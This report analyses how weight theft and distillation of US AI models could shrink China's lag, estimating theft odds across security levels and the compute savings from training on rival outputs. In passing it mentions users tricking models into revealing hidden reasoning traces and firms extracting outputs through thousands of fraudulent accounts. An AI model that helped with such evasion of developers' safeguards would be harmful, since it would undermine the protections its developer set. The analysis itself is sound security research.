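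The standard aims to keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which requires companies to start now. An analyst should therefore assume that no developer will be at SL5 in 2027 and that few, if any, will be in 2028. If the leader reaches the threshold in that period, it will have weaker protection than RAND considers necessary against a determined state.

SL4 could come sooner, but companies have not committed to it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. SL4 is now a recommendation to the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. Anthropic argues that a developer that met such requirements alone might fall behind.

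*America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, an August 2026 Transformer newsletter, quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic as saying that keeping weights from states would take "extreme" measures that seem incompatible with developing AI at high speed. Rosen says those measures would include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing employees' access. According to Mehta, she agrees that they could slow development. A leader that thinks its rivals are close behind therefore has a reason to delay these measures.

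### Why stolen methods affect the pace

A rival can also steal algorithmic insights, the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to cover them. It lists 44 routes of attack and defines five insight security levels, which add requirements to those for weights. A company that thinks its weights are the more likely target might reasonably choose SL4 for them and only the second level for its insights.

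Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are small and exist in many places. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and its researchers' heads. A useful idea can leak in a conversation or from a glance at a screen, and limits on outgoing data would not stop it. The experts in the study rated human sources and weak internal procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs upwards.

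The main defence for methods is compartmentalisation, which means letting each employee see only part of the work. The lower security levels mostly require ordinary good practice, but the top two may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights, so companies will probably protect their methods less well.

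To get a better model from a stolen method, the thief has to train one with it. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year. On that trend, a follower whose methods are a year old needs about three times as much compute as the leader for the same result. Stealing the missing year of methods would roughly triple the follower's effective compute, but its best model would stay the same until its next training run finished.

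A single theft of methods therefore gives the follower a delayed boost, while a steady leak raises its pace for as long as the leak lasts. Methods help most when the follower has also stolen weights. In the earlier example, a thief moving at half the leader's pace lost its gain after 12 months. If leaked methods raised its pace to three quarters of the leader's, the gain would last 24 months.

The measured lag already reflects any insights that have leaked so far, just as it reflects past distillation. An analyst should adjust for leaked insights only if their flow is likely to change, for instance because the leader tightens its security or a well-placed researcher leaves for a rival.

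### What the public record contains

As of December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The nearest cases are leaks, and RAND counts at least one, arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, a week or so after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases, the company had shared the weights with outsiders before they leaked, which companies don't do with their best models now.

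The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved methods rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together. During that time, he was negotiating to become the chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

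Ding was an insider, so he needed no state hacking tools. Google has one of the largest security teams in the industry, but it did not begin to question him until December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying. His case is good evidence that methods leak, but weaker evidence that weights do, because fewer people can access weights and companies watch them more closely.

Other incidents did not reach the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had used an improperly obtained key to access several models, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that the access lasted several weeks and that Anthropic ended it within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors could send the models questions but could not copy them. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from a small Indian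 security firm broke into OpenAI in September. The break-in shows that a small team could get past the outer defences, but not that the weights were within reach.

The yearly risk of weight theft could be substantial even if no theft is known. If three leading developers each had a 10% chance of losing their weights in any year, the chance of no theft over three years, or nine company-years, would be 0.9⁹, or 39%. A record of no known thefts is therefore quite compatible with a 10% risk. At a yearly risk of 30%, the chance of no theft falls to 4%, so a risk that high looks unlikely, provided that thefts become public. If only half of them did, the chance of seeing none at that risk would be 23%, and a 30% risk would be hard to rule out.

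The public would probably not hear of most thefts. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The company told its employees but not the public, and The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, but this would help only if the developer noticed the theft.

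The record of the past few years may also be a poor guide to the next few. A model from 2023 was worth less to a state than one that can find thousands of software flaws or speed up research, so states may not have tried very hard to steal it.

### What forecasters expect

*AI 2027* gives the most specific forecast. In its scenario, the leading company reaches SL3 by mid-2026, and Chinese intelligence steals its best model in February 2027. The hackers rely on spies inside the company and expect only one chance. According to Dean's supplement on security, the theft succeeds mainly because a state gives it top priority while the company's defences are built to stop criminals. The theft of methods, by contrast, is a constant trickle that began long before.

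The scenario has so far been slightly too optimistic about security. According to the Financial Times, the real companies were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, several months after the fictional company reached that level. This supports the scenario's claim that a state could steal the weights, but it is weak evidence about the date of a theft, which depends on when a government decides to try. The scenario had to pick a date, and its choice of February 2027 was not meant to imply that a theft then was certain.

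Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted more broadly in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that US companies would leak the key methods for advanced AI to China within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security. That period has passed, and no public evidence shows a leak of that size. But such a leak would be hard to detect, because a follower could make similar progress by discovering the methods independently.

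Security officials and company staff mostly judge whether a theft would succeed. Rosen thinks SL3 is well below what a company needs against China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. Karnofsky doubts that a fast-moving company could keep a state out at all. Their agreement is notable because they have different interests.

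Their agreement does not give a yearly chance of theft, which also depends on how often theft is attempted. If a top-priority operation would succeed 60% of the time but is attempted in only one year in ten, the chance of a theft by that route is 6% a year. Most disagreement about the final figure is probably about the frequency of attempts, which outsiders know least about.

### From a security level to a yearly chance

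An analyst can estimate the two parts separately for each class of attacker. Let $q_i$ be the chance that class $i$ makes a serious attempt in the year, and $s_i$ the chance that the attempt succeeds. If the classes act independently, the chance of at least one theft is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - q_i s_i)$$

Suppose that in a given year there is a 30% chance of a serious attempt by criminals or an insider, a 40% chance of a standard state operation, and a 10% chance of a top-priority one. The table's success rates for each security level are illustrative guesses, but they have to be consistent with RAND's definitions. For example, a company at SL4 should usually stop a standard state operation, so the success rate for such an operation at SL4 has to be well below half.

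| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of criminals or an insider | 10% | 2% | about 0 |
| Success of a standard state operation | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Success of a top-priority operation | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **Yearly chance of theft** | **20%** | **8%** | **3%** |
| **The same, if the chance of a top-priority attempt is 40%** | **35%** | **20%** | **9%** |

For a company at SL3, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.97 × 0.88 × 0.94, or about 20%. Moving to SL4 cuts this to 8%. But if the model has meanwhile become so valuable that a top-priority attempt is four times as likely, the chance is back at 20%. As models become more valuable, security has to improve just to keep the risk constant, and an analyst who tracks only the companies' defences will miss the rise in attempted thefts.

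The estimate should also depend on who the thief is. The 20% covers theft by anyone, but an estimate of how far one particular follower trails should count only theft by that follower, plus any chance that another thief sells or publishes the model. If that follower would make half of the state attempts, its own chance of getting the weights is about 9%.

The chance of theft also depends on the model. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and few would risk much for an old closed one. A widely sold model may run in many data centres, each of which needs protection. An internal model may run in fewer places and have fewer users, so each attempt to steal it should be less likely to succeed, but it is worth more, so it should attract more attempts. An analyst should give separate figures for the best public model and the best internal one, because a single figure for "the leader's weights"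 hides these differences.

When there are several leaders, the follower needs to steal weights from only one of them. If three companies each had a 20% risk of theft and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%. In practice, the companies share suppliers and kinds of software, and a state may concentrate on the easiest target, so the true figure is between 20% and 49%.

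Risks combine across years in the same way, so a 20% risk in 2027 and again in 2028 makes a 36% risk over the two years. Separate estimates for each year are better than one total, because both the defences and the value of the weights are changing. A theft in 2028 would also shorten the lag by a different number of months than a theft in 2027.

### Reasons for a lower or a higher figure

Someone who doubts that states will try very hard could defend a yearly chance of theft much lower than 20%. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of an attempt by criminals or an insider, with a 5% chance of success; a 20% chance of a standard state operation, with a 10% chance of success; and a 5% chance of a top-priority state operation, with a 40% chance of success. The yearly chance of theft is then about 5%. These success rates assume that the companies' defences are better than the recent assessments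 suggest.

Constantin describes companies that have begun to treat espionage as a serious problem. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, put an FBI veteran in charge of corporate security and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has hired from US intelligence to watch for risks among its own staff, and Meta keeps other employees out of the building that houses its leading AI researchers. These steps mostly address insiders, the people most likely to help in a state operation. A terabyte file of weights is also much harder to remove unnoticed than the two thousand pages taken from Google in the Ding case.

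The motives for theft are also mixed. The commercial motive is weak if Banerjee is right that reselling a stolen model earns little. Chinese developers have good open models of their own and can narrow the gap further by distillation at much less risk. An operation against a leading US company could expose hacking tools and spies that a government wants for other purposes, and could bring retaliation if the company traced it. A government that expects AI to matter mainly as a commercial technology might well decide that the weights are not worth these risks.

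That reasoning weakens as the alternatives to theft disappear. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* argues that theft becomes more attractive as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder. Keeping the best models internal has the same effect. A policy that slows distillation should therefore raise the analyst's estimate of attempted theft, at least a little.

Anthropic gives two more reasons to expect the problem to worsen. Companies are adding compute at many providers, some less secure than others, so there are more places to attack. AI is also improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. The break-in at OpenAI is a small example, because the researchers used a rival company's model to do it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws, but someone still has to make each repair.

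States are already interested. In the stock market filing that Constantin cites, Anthropic reported that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that states could pressure staff after they joined. Someone had also hidden a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. Together, these incidents make it hard to defend an attempt rate near zero, though neither proves that a government has tried to take weights.

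Large technology companies have also failed to keep state hackers out. Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023 and later accessed some of its source code. Microsoft has far more security staff than any company that only develops AI, and it had known for years that states were targeting it. Source code is easier to steal than a model's weights, so the two are not directly comparable, but the breach suggests that a 30% success rate for a standard state operation is not exaggerated.

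For a leader near SL3 in 2027, most defensible estimates of the yearly chance of theft fall between 5% and 35%, and about 20% is a reasonable middle. The chance is in the lower half of that range only if the defences are better than outsiders think or governments have decided not to make a serious attempt. It is in the upper half only if a government has made the theft a top priority, which is more likely if the leader's internal models can speed up AI research and nobody else has anything close.

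## Estimating how far distillation moves a rival

An estimate of the gap can include distillation without weighting it by its probability, as it must for theft, because Chinese developers already train on the outputs of US models. How many months they gain from this is an open question, and depends on the stage of training at which they use those outputs.

### How a teacher's outputs enter training

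*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists four uses of a teacher. The teacher can write training examples, supply its reasoning, clean data the follower already has, or grade the student's attempts.

The basic form of distillation is fine-tuning on model-written examples, which researchers call synthetic data. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, several of which describe this method. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. In a 2026 project, researchers used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to divide programming work among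 several AI agents.

A student trained this way learns only from situations the teacher got into. If the student makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on, and over a long task such mistakes accumulate.

The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, attributes their value to reasoning being the most expensive capability to build. US developers often hide the traces, although some users still trick the models into revealing them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open Olmo models, says he thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the traces. If he is right, a leader that hides its traces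 well makes distillation less useful to a follower, even if it can't stop the follower from opening accounts.

Cleaning means having the teacher remove duplicates, errors and junk from a training set. It passes on the teacher's judgement of quality but few of its skills. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Lambert responded in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly benign processing of this kind, and that many different models can do it. A follower that lost access to the leader's models could therefore do most of its cleaning with an open-weight model.

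Grading attempts during reinforcement learning is the most disputed use. A test program can grade a short piece of code, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable grader. CNAS thinks followers use US models for this. Lambert expects little benefit, because such graders are unreliable and nobody could afford to run the strongest models on so many attempts. The scale of one disclosed case supports him. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude partly for grading, but it counted only about 150,000 exchanges in all, roughly enough for one small experiment. For comparison, *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports using 150,000 to 175,000 attempts to train a 30-billion-weight model in a single subject.

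Ma and colleagues also describe a more powerful method, on-policy distillation, which a developer can use if it holds the teacher's weights. The student writes its own answer. The teacher then gives, for every token (the fragment of text that a model produces at each step), the probability that it would have written the same one. The correction for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

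If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the correction is −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write that token again. The student learns from its own mistakes and gets a correction at every token instead of one score per attempt. In Xiaomi's experiment, the student matched its teacher at following instructions after about 25,000 examples, while reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects needed 150,000 or more to get close to that level.

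Customers of closed models can't do this, because the services don't return the probabilities. Followers mostly use it on their own models. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 combine the skills of several specialist teachers in this way. So the distillation mentioned in a Chinese technical report may not involve a US model.

A thief with stolen weights would have the probabilities, but they might not help as much as expected. Ma and colleagues first used a maths teacher trained from the same starting model as the student, then replaced it with a much larger and stronger model. The student initially averaged 50% on two maths competitions. Training with the original teacher raised that to 58%, while training with the stronger one lowered it to 49%. In a second version of the experiment with the stronger teacher, training collapsed and the score fell below 1%.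 The stronger teacher failed to help because it and the student expressed themselves too differently. This is only one pair of models, and a thief could probably reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text.

### What the student keeps

The best-known measurement comes from DeepSeek, which trained a series of smaller models on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists them by the number of weights that each uses per token:

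| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student loses about nine points on GPQA Diamond. The smallest scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, yet it gets 83.9% on MATH. Evidently a small model can hold routine mathematics but not broad scientific knowledge. According to Epoch AI's notes, these students learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's own paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on about 800,000 written examples. A follower could fine-tune on a closed model's traces in the same way if it obtained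 them.

Distillation can fall short even when the student is as large as its teacher. Ma and colleagues trained a specialist in each of three subjects by reinforcement learning, then had the original model imitate the specialists' transcripts. It picked up all of the specialist's advantage in instruction following, about 81% in maths and 65% in software engineering. The software tasks ran to as many as 50 rounds of interaction, so the student had far more chances to go wrong in ways the transcripts didn't cover. This matters for a threshold such as automating AI research, which depends on long tasks.

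For a follower short of chips, the most useful figure would be how much compute distillation saves. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched models that had used orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, but on GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the test, it is a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound on how much distillation contributed to that saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

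From this, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving in compute, but not enough to cover a tenfold gap. The evidence is thin. Distillation saved tokens in one case and weights in the other, and neither saving converts neatly into compute.

### How much data the follower gets

Published figures for the volume of distilled data range from 4 billion tokens to 400 billion:

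| Data | Examples or exchanges | Tokens in each | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that trained R1's students | 800,000 | 5,000 | 4 billion |
| R1's own fine-tuning set | not given | not given | 6.4 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | not given | not given | 20 billion |
| MiniMax's use of Claude | 10 million | 10,000 | 100 billion |
| Use of Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | 10,000 to 25,000 | 150 to 400 billion |

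The two smallest figures are closer than they look. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1 and to train its student models, and assuming 8,000 tokens per example instead of 5,000 would raise the total from 4 billion tokens to 6.4 billion. The two largest figures also agree. MiniMax accounted for most of the 16 million exchanges, and Epoch AI rounded MiniMax's count down and used the low end of Interconnects' range for the length of each exchange.

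The 16 million exchanges contained an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. A third of that is 50 to 133 billion, or eight to 21 times R1's whole fine-tuning set. This is about one order of magnitude, whereas CNAS argues that even a third would exceed the set by orders of magnitude. The exchanges were divided very unevenly. On Lambert's assumptions, MiniMax got 20 to 50 times as many tokens as R1's set contains, Moonshot got five to 13 times as many, and DeepSeek got between a quarter and three fifths as many. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible. These figures cover only the exchanges that one US company detected.

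The volume was large enough to matter for a developer of MiniMax's size. Lambert thinks that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, and that a tenfold increase on Olmo 3's 20 billion would be very reasonable. Generating that much data takes a lot of computing. The Allen Institute used millions of GPU hours to generate synthetic data for Olmo 3. A follower that uses a rival's service shifts much of that work to the rival's chips.

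Volume is still a crude measure. If the token counts include earlier steps that an agent resends with every request, much of the text is repetition. Researchers have also often found that a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. In his later article, Lambert adds that teams building open fine-tuning sets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. A follower's gain from distillation therefore doesn't necessarily grow as the leader's model improves.

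### Turning a compute saving into months

Let $R$ be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and $s$ the factor by which distillation stretches the follower's compute. Let $T$ be the number of months of progress that a tenfold compute advantage is worth. If progress depends only on effective compute, then

$$\text{lag} = T \log_{10}\left(\frac{R}{s}\right)$$

Astral Codex Ten's estimate, one to two years for a tenfold advantage, puts $T$ between 12 and 24. With a tenfold compute gap, the lag in months would be:

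| Saving from distillation ($s$) | Lag if $T$ = 12 | Lag if $T$ = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

A threefold saving removes between 5.7 and 11.5 months from the lead. Chhabra estimates that the US lead would be about 18 months without distillation, compared with six to nine months now, which implies that distillation removes nine to 12 months. Anthropic's estimate is therefore at the high end but compatible with a several-fold saving.

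These numbers are probably too high because they reflect savings on all the follower's compute, including the experiments that use most of it. Suppose a follower uses 30% of its compute for final training runs and 70% for experiments, and distillation cuts the compute for the final runs alone by 80%. Its total compute use falls by 24%, so $s$ is about 1.3 and distillation moves it forward by only 1.4 to 2.9 months. The true figure is probably between these estimates and the earlier ones, since good examples also spare the follower some experiments on its data. About five months is a defensible middle figure, in a range from one month to a year.

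### Whether distillation drives Chinese progress

US officials put the effect of distillation near the top of that range or above it. One official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

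CNAS infers that distillation is important from the effort firms put into it. Competent firms in a very competitive market keep paying for it and adapting to new defences, which would be a serious strategic error if it didn't work. CNAS also cites Chinese engineers who have described their industry as reliant on shortcuts, and notes that China has a less developed industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning tasks. The firms' effort shows that distillation is worth its cost, but not that the gain is large, because fraudulent accounts are cheap compared with data centres and a firm would buy them even for a modest gain.

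Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that most of this is oversold. In his account, distilled data gives the student model a "cold start" by getting it to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts then makes the big improvements. Another model's transcripts are useless in that stage, and even harmful. The hard parts are building varied tasks that the student can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably, which a developer has to do for itself. Millidge points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pre-trained model with reinforcement learning alone. That version was less efficient and somewhat odd, but it learned to reason. China also has plenty of experts who could write examples, as US developers pay people to do, but distilling a model is cheaper.

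Lambert reaches a similar conclusion from how developers build current models. They first fine-tune a model on around a million prompts, then do more rounds of generating and filtering data and a great deal of reinforcement learning. GLM-5, for instance, went through one stage of fine-tuning and then three of reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. Lambert expects the share of performance that comes from distillation to keep falling as developers use more reinforcement learning.

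Still, a cold start can help a lot. CNAS argues that a student with better fine-tuning can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones, and the advantage compounds. Suppose a student solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and fine-tuning on a teacher's traces raises that to one in 20. It then gets 50 times as many successes to learn from for the same compute. If it already solved such problems one time in five, a teacher would help much less. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning needs some initial success but says getting it is rarely the bottleneck. That is probably true of mathematics and ordinary coding, which every serious developer can now train models to do, and less true of new skills.

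In September, US authorities alleged that Moonshot had extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Lambert thinks Fable 5 is unlikely to have had any effect as a teacher, because the two models were released less than two months apart. Moonshot could have collected data and run a late round of fine-tuning in that time, but it could hardly have done much reinforcement learning on top. The extraction may therefore have been real but had only a small effect on Kimi K3.

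Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. The US companies want protection from cheaper rivals, and CNAS recommends sanctions and tighter chip controls. Lambert and Millidge both work for organisations that distil other models. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) takes the middle position that distillation is an important problem, but that Chinese developers also have fundamental capability of their own that keeps them competitive. A gain of about five months would fit that view. It would be large relative to a seven-month lag, but most of a Chinese model's capability would still come from its developer's own work.

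### Two explanations of the steady lag

*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, takes the steadiness of China's lag since early 2025 as evidence of copying. In Mahmood's account, the leader releases a model, followers collect its outputs and retrain, and they release their own models a few months later. Mahmood argues that independent innovation explains such a consistent pattern less well. The newsletter writer aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, also describes a cycle, in which exclusive access ends, procurement and post-training follow, and the gap narrows. On that account, a lab can be months behind without being worse at research.

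Epoch AI's simpler explanation, which it also calls a weak guess, is that the capability gap hasn't changed much because the overall compute gap hasn't.

Copying is fast enough to fit the dates. CNAS notes that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and Epoch AI allows about three months for a new training run. Adding a month or more before the run to prepare data, and the same after it to refine the model, brings the total close to the measured lag.

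But a steady lag doesn't favour copying over compute as the explanation. In the formula above, the lag is constant whenever $R/s$ is constant, so a fixed compute gap produces a steady lag with no distillation or with distillation that always saves the same factor. The size of the lag is slightly more informative. If the compute gap is tenfold, a lag of seven months means that something is making the follower's compute 2.6 times as effective if $T$ is 12, or five times if $T$ is 24. Distillation could account for all of that, but so could published methods, good engineering, smuggled or rented chips, or any mixture of these.

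Copying ideas can produce the same delay without a teacher model. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from little more than a high-level description of the design. According to Epoch AI, the rival scored 80.3% on a standard measure, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, with roughly half the compute.

The lag has also varied, from four to 14 months by Epoch AI's measurements. Neither a copying cycle of fixed length nor a constant compute gap would produce that variation. Some of it probably came from the arrival of reasoning models, which gave an unusually large boost to the developers who mastered the method first.

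Separating the explanations would require one cause to change while the other stayed the same. Suppose Chinese developers lost access to US models but kept their chips. The lag should widen within one release cycle if copying explains it, and change little if compute does. If chip controls tightened while access stayed the same, the predictions would be reversed.

The second half of 2026 was an imperfect test of this kind. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"), reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis's latest ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. But chip controls and the crackdown on distillation tightened at the same time. Artificial Analysis had also changed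 its benchmarks in late October, and a Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi suspects that US developers are also ahead because they now use their own models to speed up their research. All of these would widen the measured gap, which makes the effect of distillation hard to isolate.

How far distillation moves a rival matters most to a leader considering a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, and ask what the gap would look like if US companies slowed. If the follower's progress comes mostly from distillation, it should slow as it approaches the leader's last released model, but if its own compute and talent drive most of that progress, it will keep advancing and could overtake the leader. Either way, it would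 first close much of a seven-month gap, because it could still learn from the released models.

### Why public data cannot separate the causes

CNAS describes an experiment that would directly measure how much distillation contributes. Researchers would train two copies of a Chinese developer's base model under otherwise identical conditions, one with the distilled data and one without. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't have the base model, the developer's private training data, or the distilled data, which is scattered across the companies that host US models. At full scale, the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today and probably more than $1 billion by 2027.

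Benchmark scores are not enough to estimate how far distillation moves a rival. Chinese models come close to US ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but are further behind on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. One would expect this pattern if coding skills are easy to extract from a teacher model, but also if developers with limited resources concentrate on skills that customers pay for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a related problem in its estimate of algorithmic progress. The amount of synthetic data used to train recent models was unclear, so the paper gives results both with and without the models it classed as distilled.

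A smaller version of the paired experiment is affordable, and CNAS recommends controlled experiments across different methods and model sizes. To address the dispute with Lambert and Millidge, both students would need the same reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A comparison before that stage would overstate the teacher's contribution if reinforcement learning later closes most of the difference. The experiment would measure how much extra compute the student without a teacher needs to reach the same score. Distillation is a convenience if that student needs 20% more compute, but the US officials are largely right if it needs three times as much. A third student, trained on expert-written examples that cost as much as the distilled data, would show what a follower could do if it lost its teacher.

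Even a careful experiment would leave doubts. Millidge is sceptical that anyone can now assemble a large training set free of reasoning traces, because they are all over the internet, so a student trained without a teacher would also get some help from them. CNAS adds that results from problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may not carry over to problems that take 10 million. The longer problems are the most relevant to automating research.

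### A continuous pull with some sudden gains

Distillation moves a follower's general ability toward the leader's continuously, whereas weight theft produces a sudden jump when the thief first runs the stolen model. The follower has to collect data, fine-tune, and do its own reinforcement learning, and users get the improvement in its next release.

A rival can gain narrow skills much faster. Interconnects reports that a developer without a full training pipeline for some capability can get a massive boost by quickly distilling data from the leading model in that area. Lambert later gives the example of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which US models are far ahead. The gain should be most sudden where the student model almost never succeeds unaided and the solutions are fairly short and can be checked automatically. Physics calculations, mathematics and following precise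 instructions fit that description, but long software projects fit it poorly, as the 65% in Xiaomi's experiment suggests.

Distillation's effect on hacking skill is harder to estimate. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer holds consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1. A student can outperform its teacher, as in Ma and colleagues' larger test, where the combined student scored 84.4% in a maths competition and its specialist teacher scored 82.6%. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. If a threshold depends on one skill, an analyst should look at tests of that skill after every major release by the follower, because a sudden gain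 may not show up in the general lag.

The measured lag already includes the general effect of distillation, so a forecast should include the figure of about five months only when access to teacher models changes.

If the leader managed to cut off all access, the lag would grow by no more than a month per month, even if the follower made no progress. The follower would probably still progress, because it would keep the data it had collected, and it could hire experts to write examples and learn from other Chinese models, several with open weights, that had already been trained on US outputs. It would be reasonable to add two or three months to the projected lag over the following year, and the full five only if those substitutes turned out to be poor. If the leader instead released a much stronger model with visible reasoning, the estimated lag would shrink after the few months a follower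 needs to retrain.

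## Checking whether a shortcut has been taken

A forecast of the gap depends partly on whether the follower has already taken a shortcut. For distillation, an analyst has to establish that the follower collected answers from the leader's model, trained on them, and improved its own model as a result. In 2026, US companies and agencies published a lot of evidence of collection, some evidence of training, and very little evidence of improvement. Weight theft is harder to check, because a thief can use a stolen model without contacting its owner again.

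### What a developer's account records show

A developer that sells access to a model records what each account asks and when. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic identified the three companies from internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It used the request data to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek, and matched the data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and checked the timing of the requests against MiniMax's published product plans.

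In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a distillation campaign in a letter that Reuters saw. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that the letter described the campaign as a way to speed up China's progress towards the abilities of Mythos Preview. According to SCSP, the campaign involved over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts.

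Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed in September and covers seven companies. It includes a much larger figure for Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges in three months.

| Anthropic's disclosure | Company | Period counted | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 |
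| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
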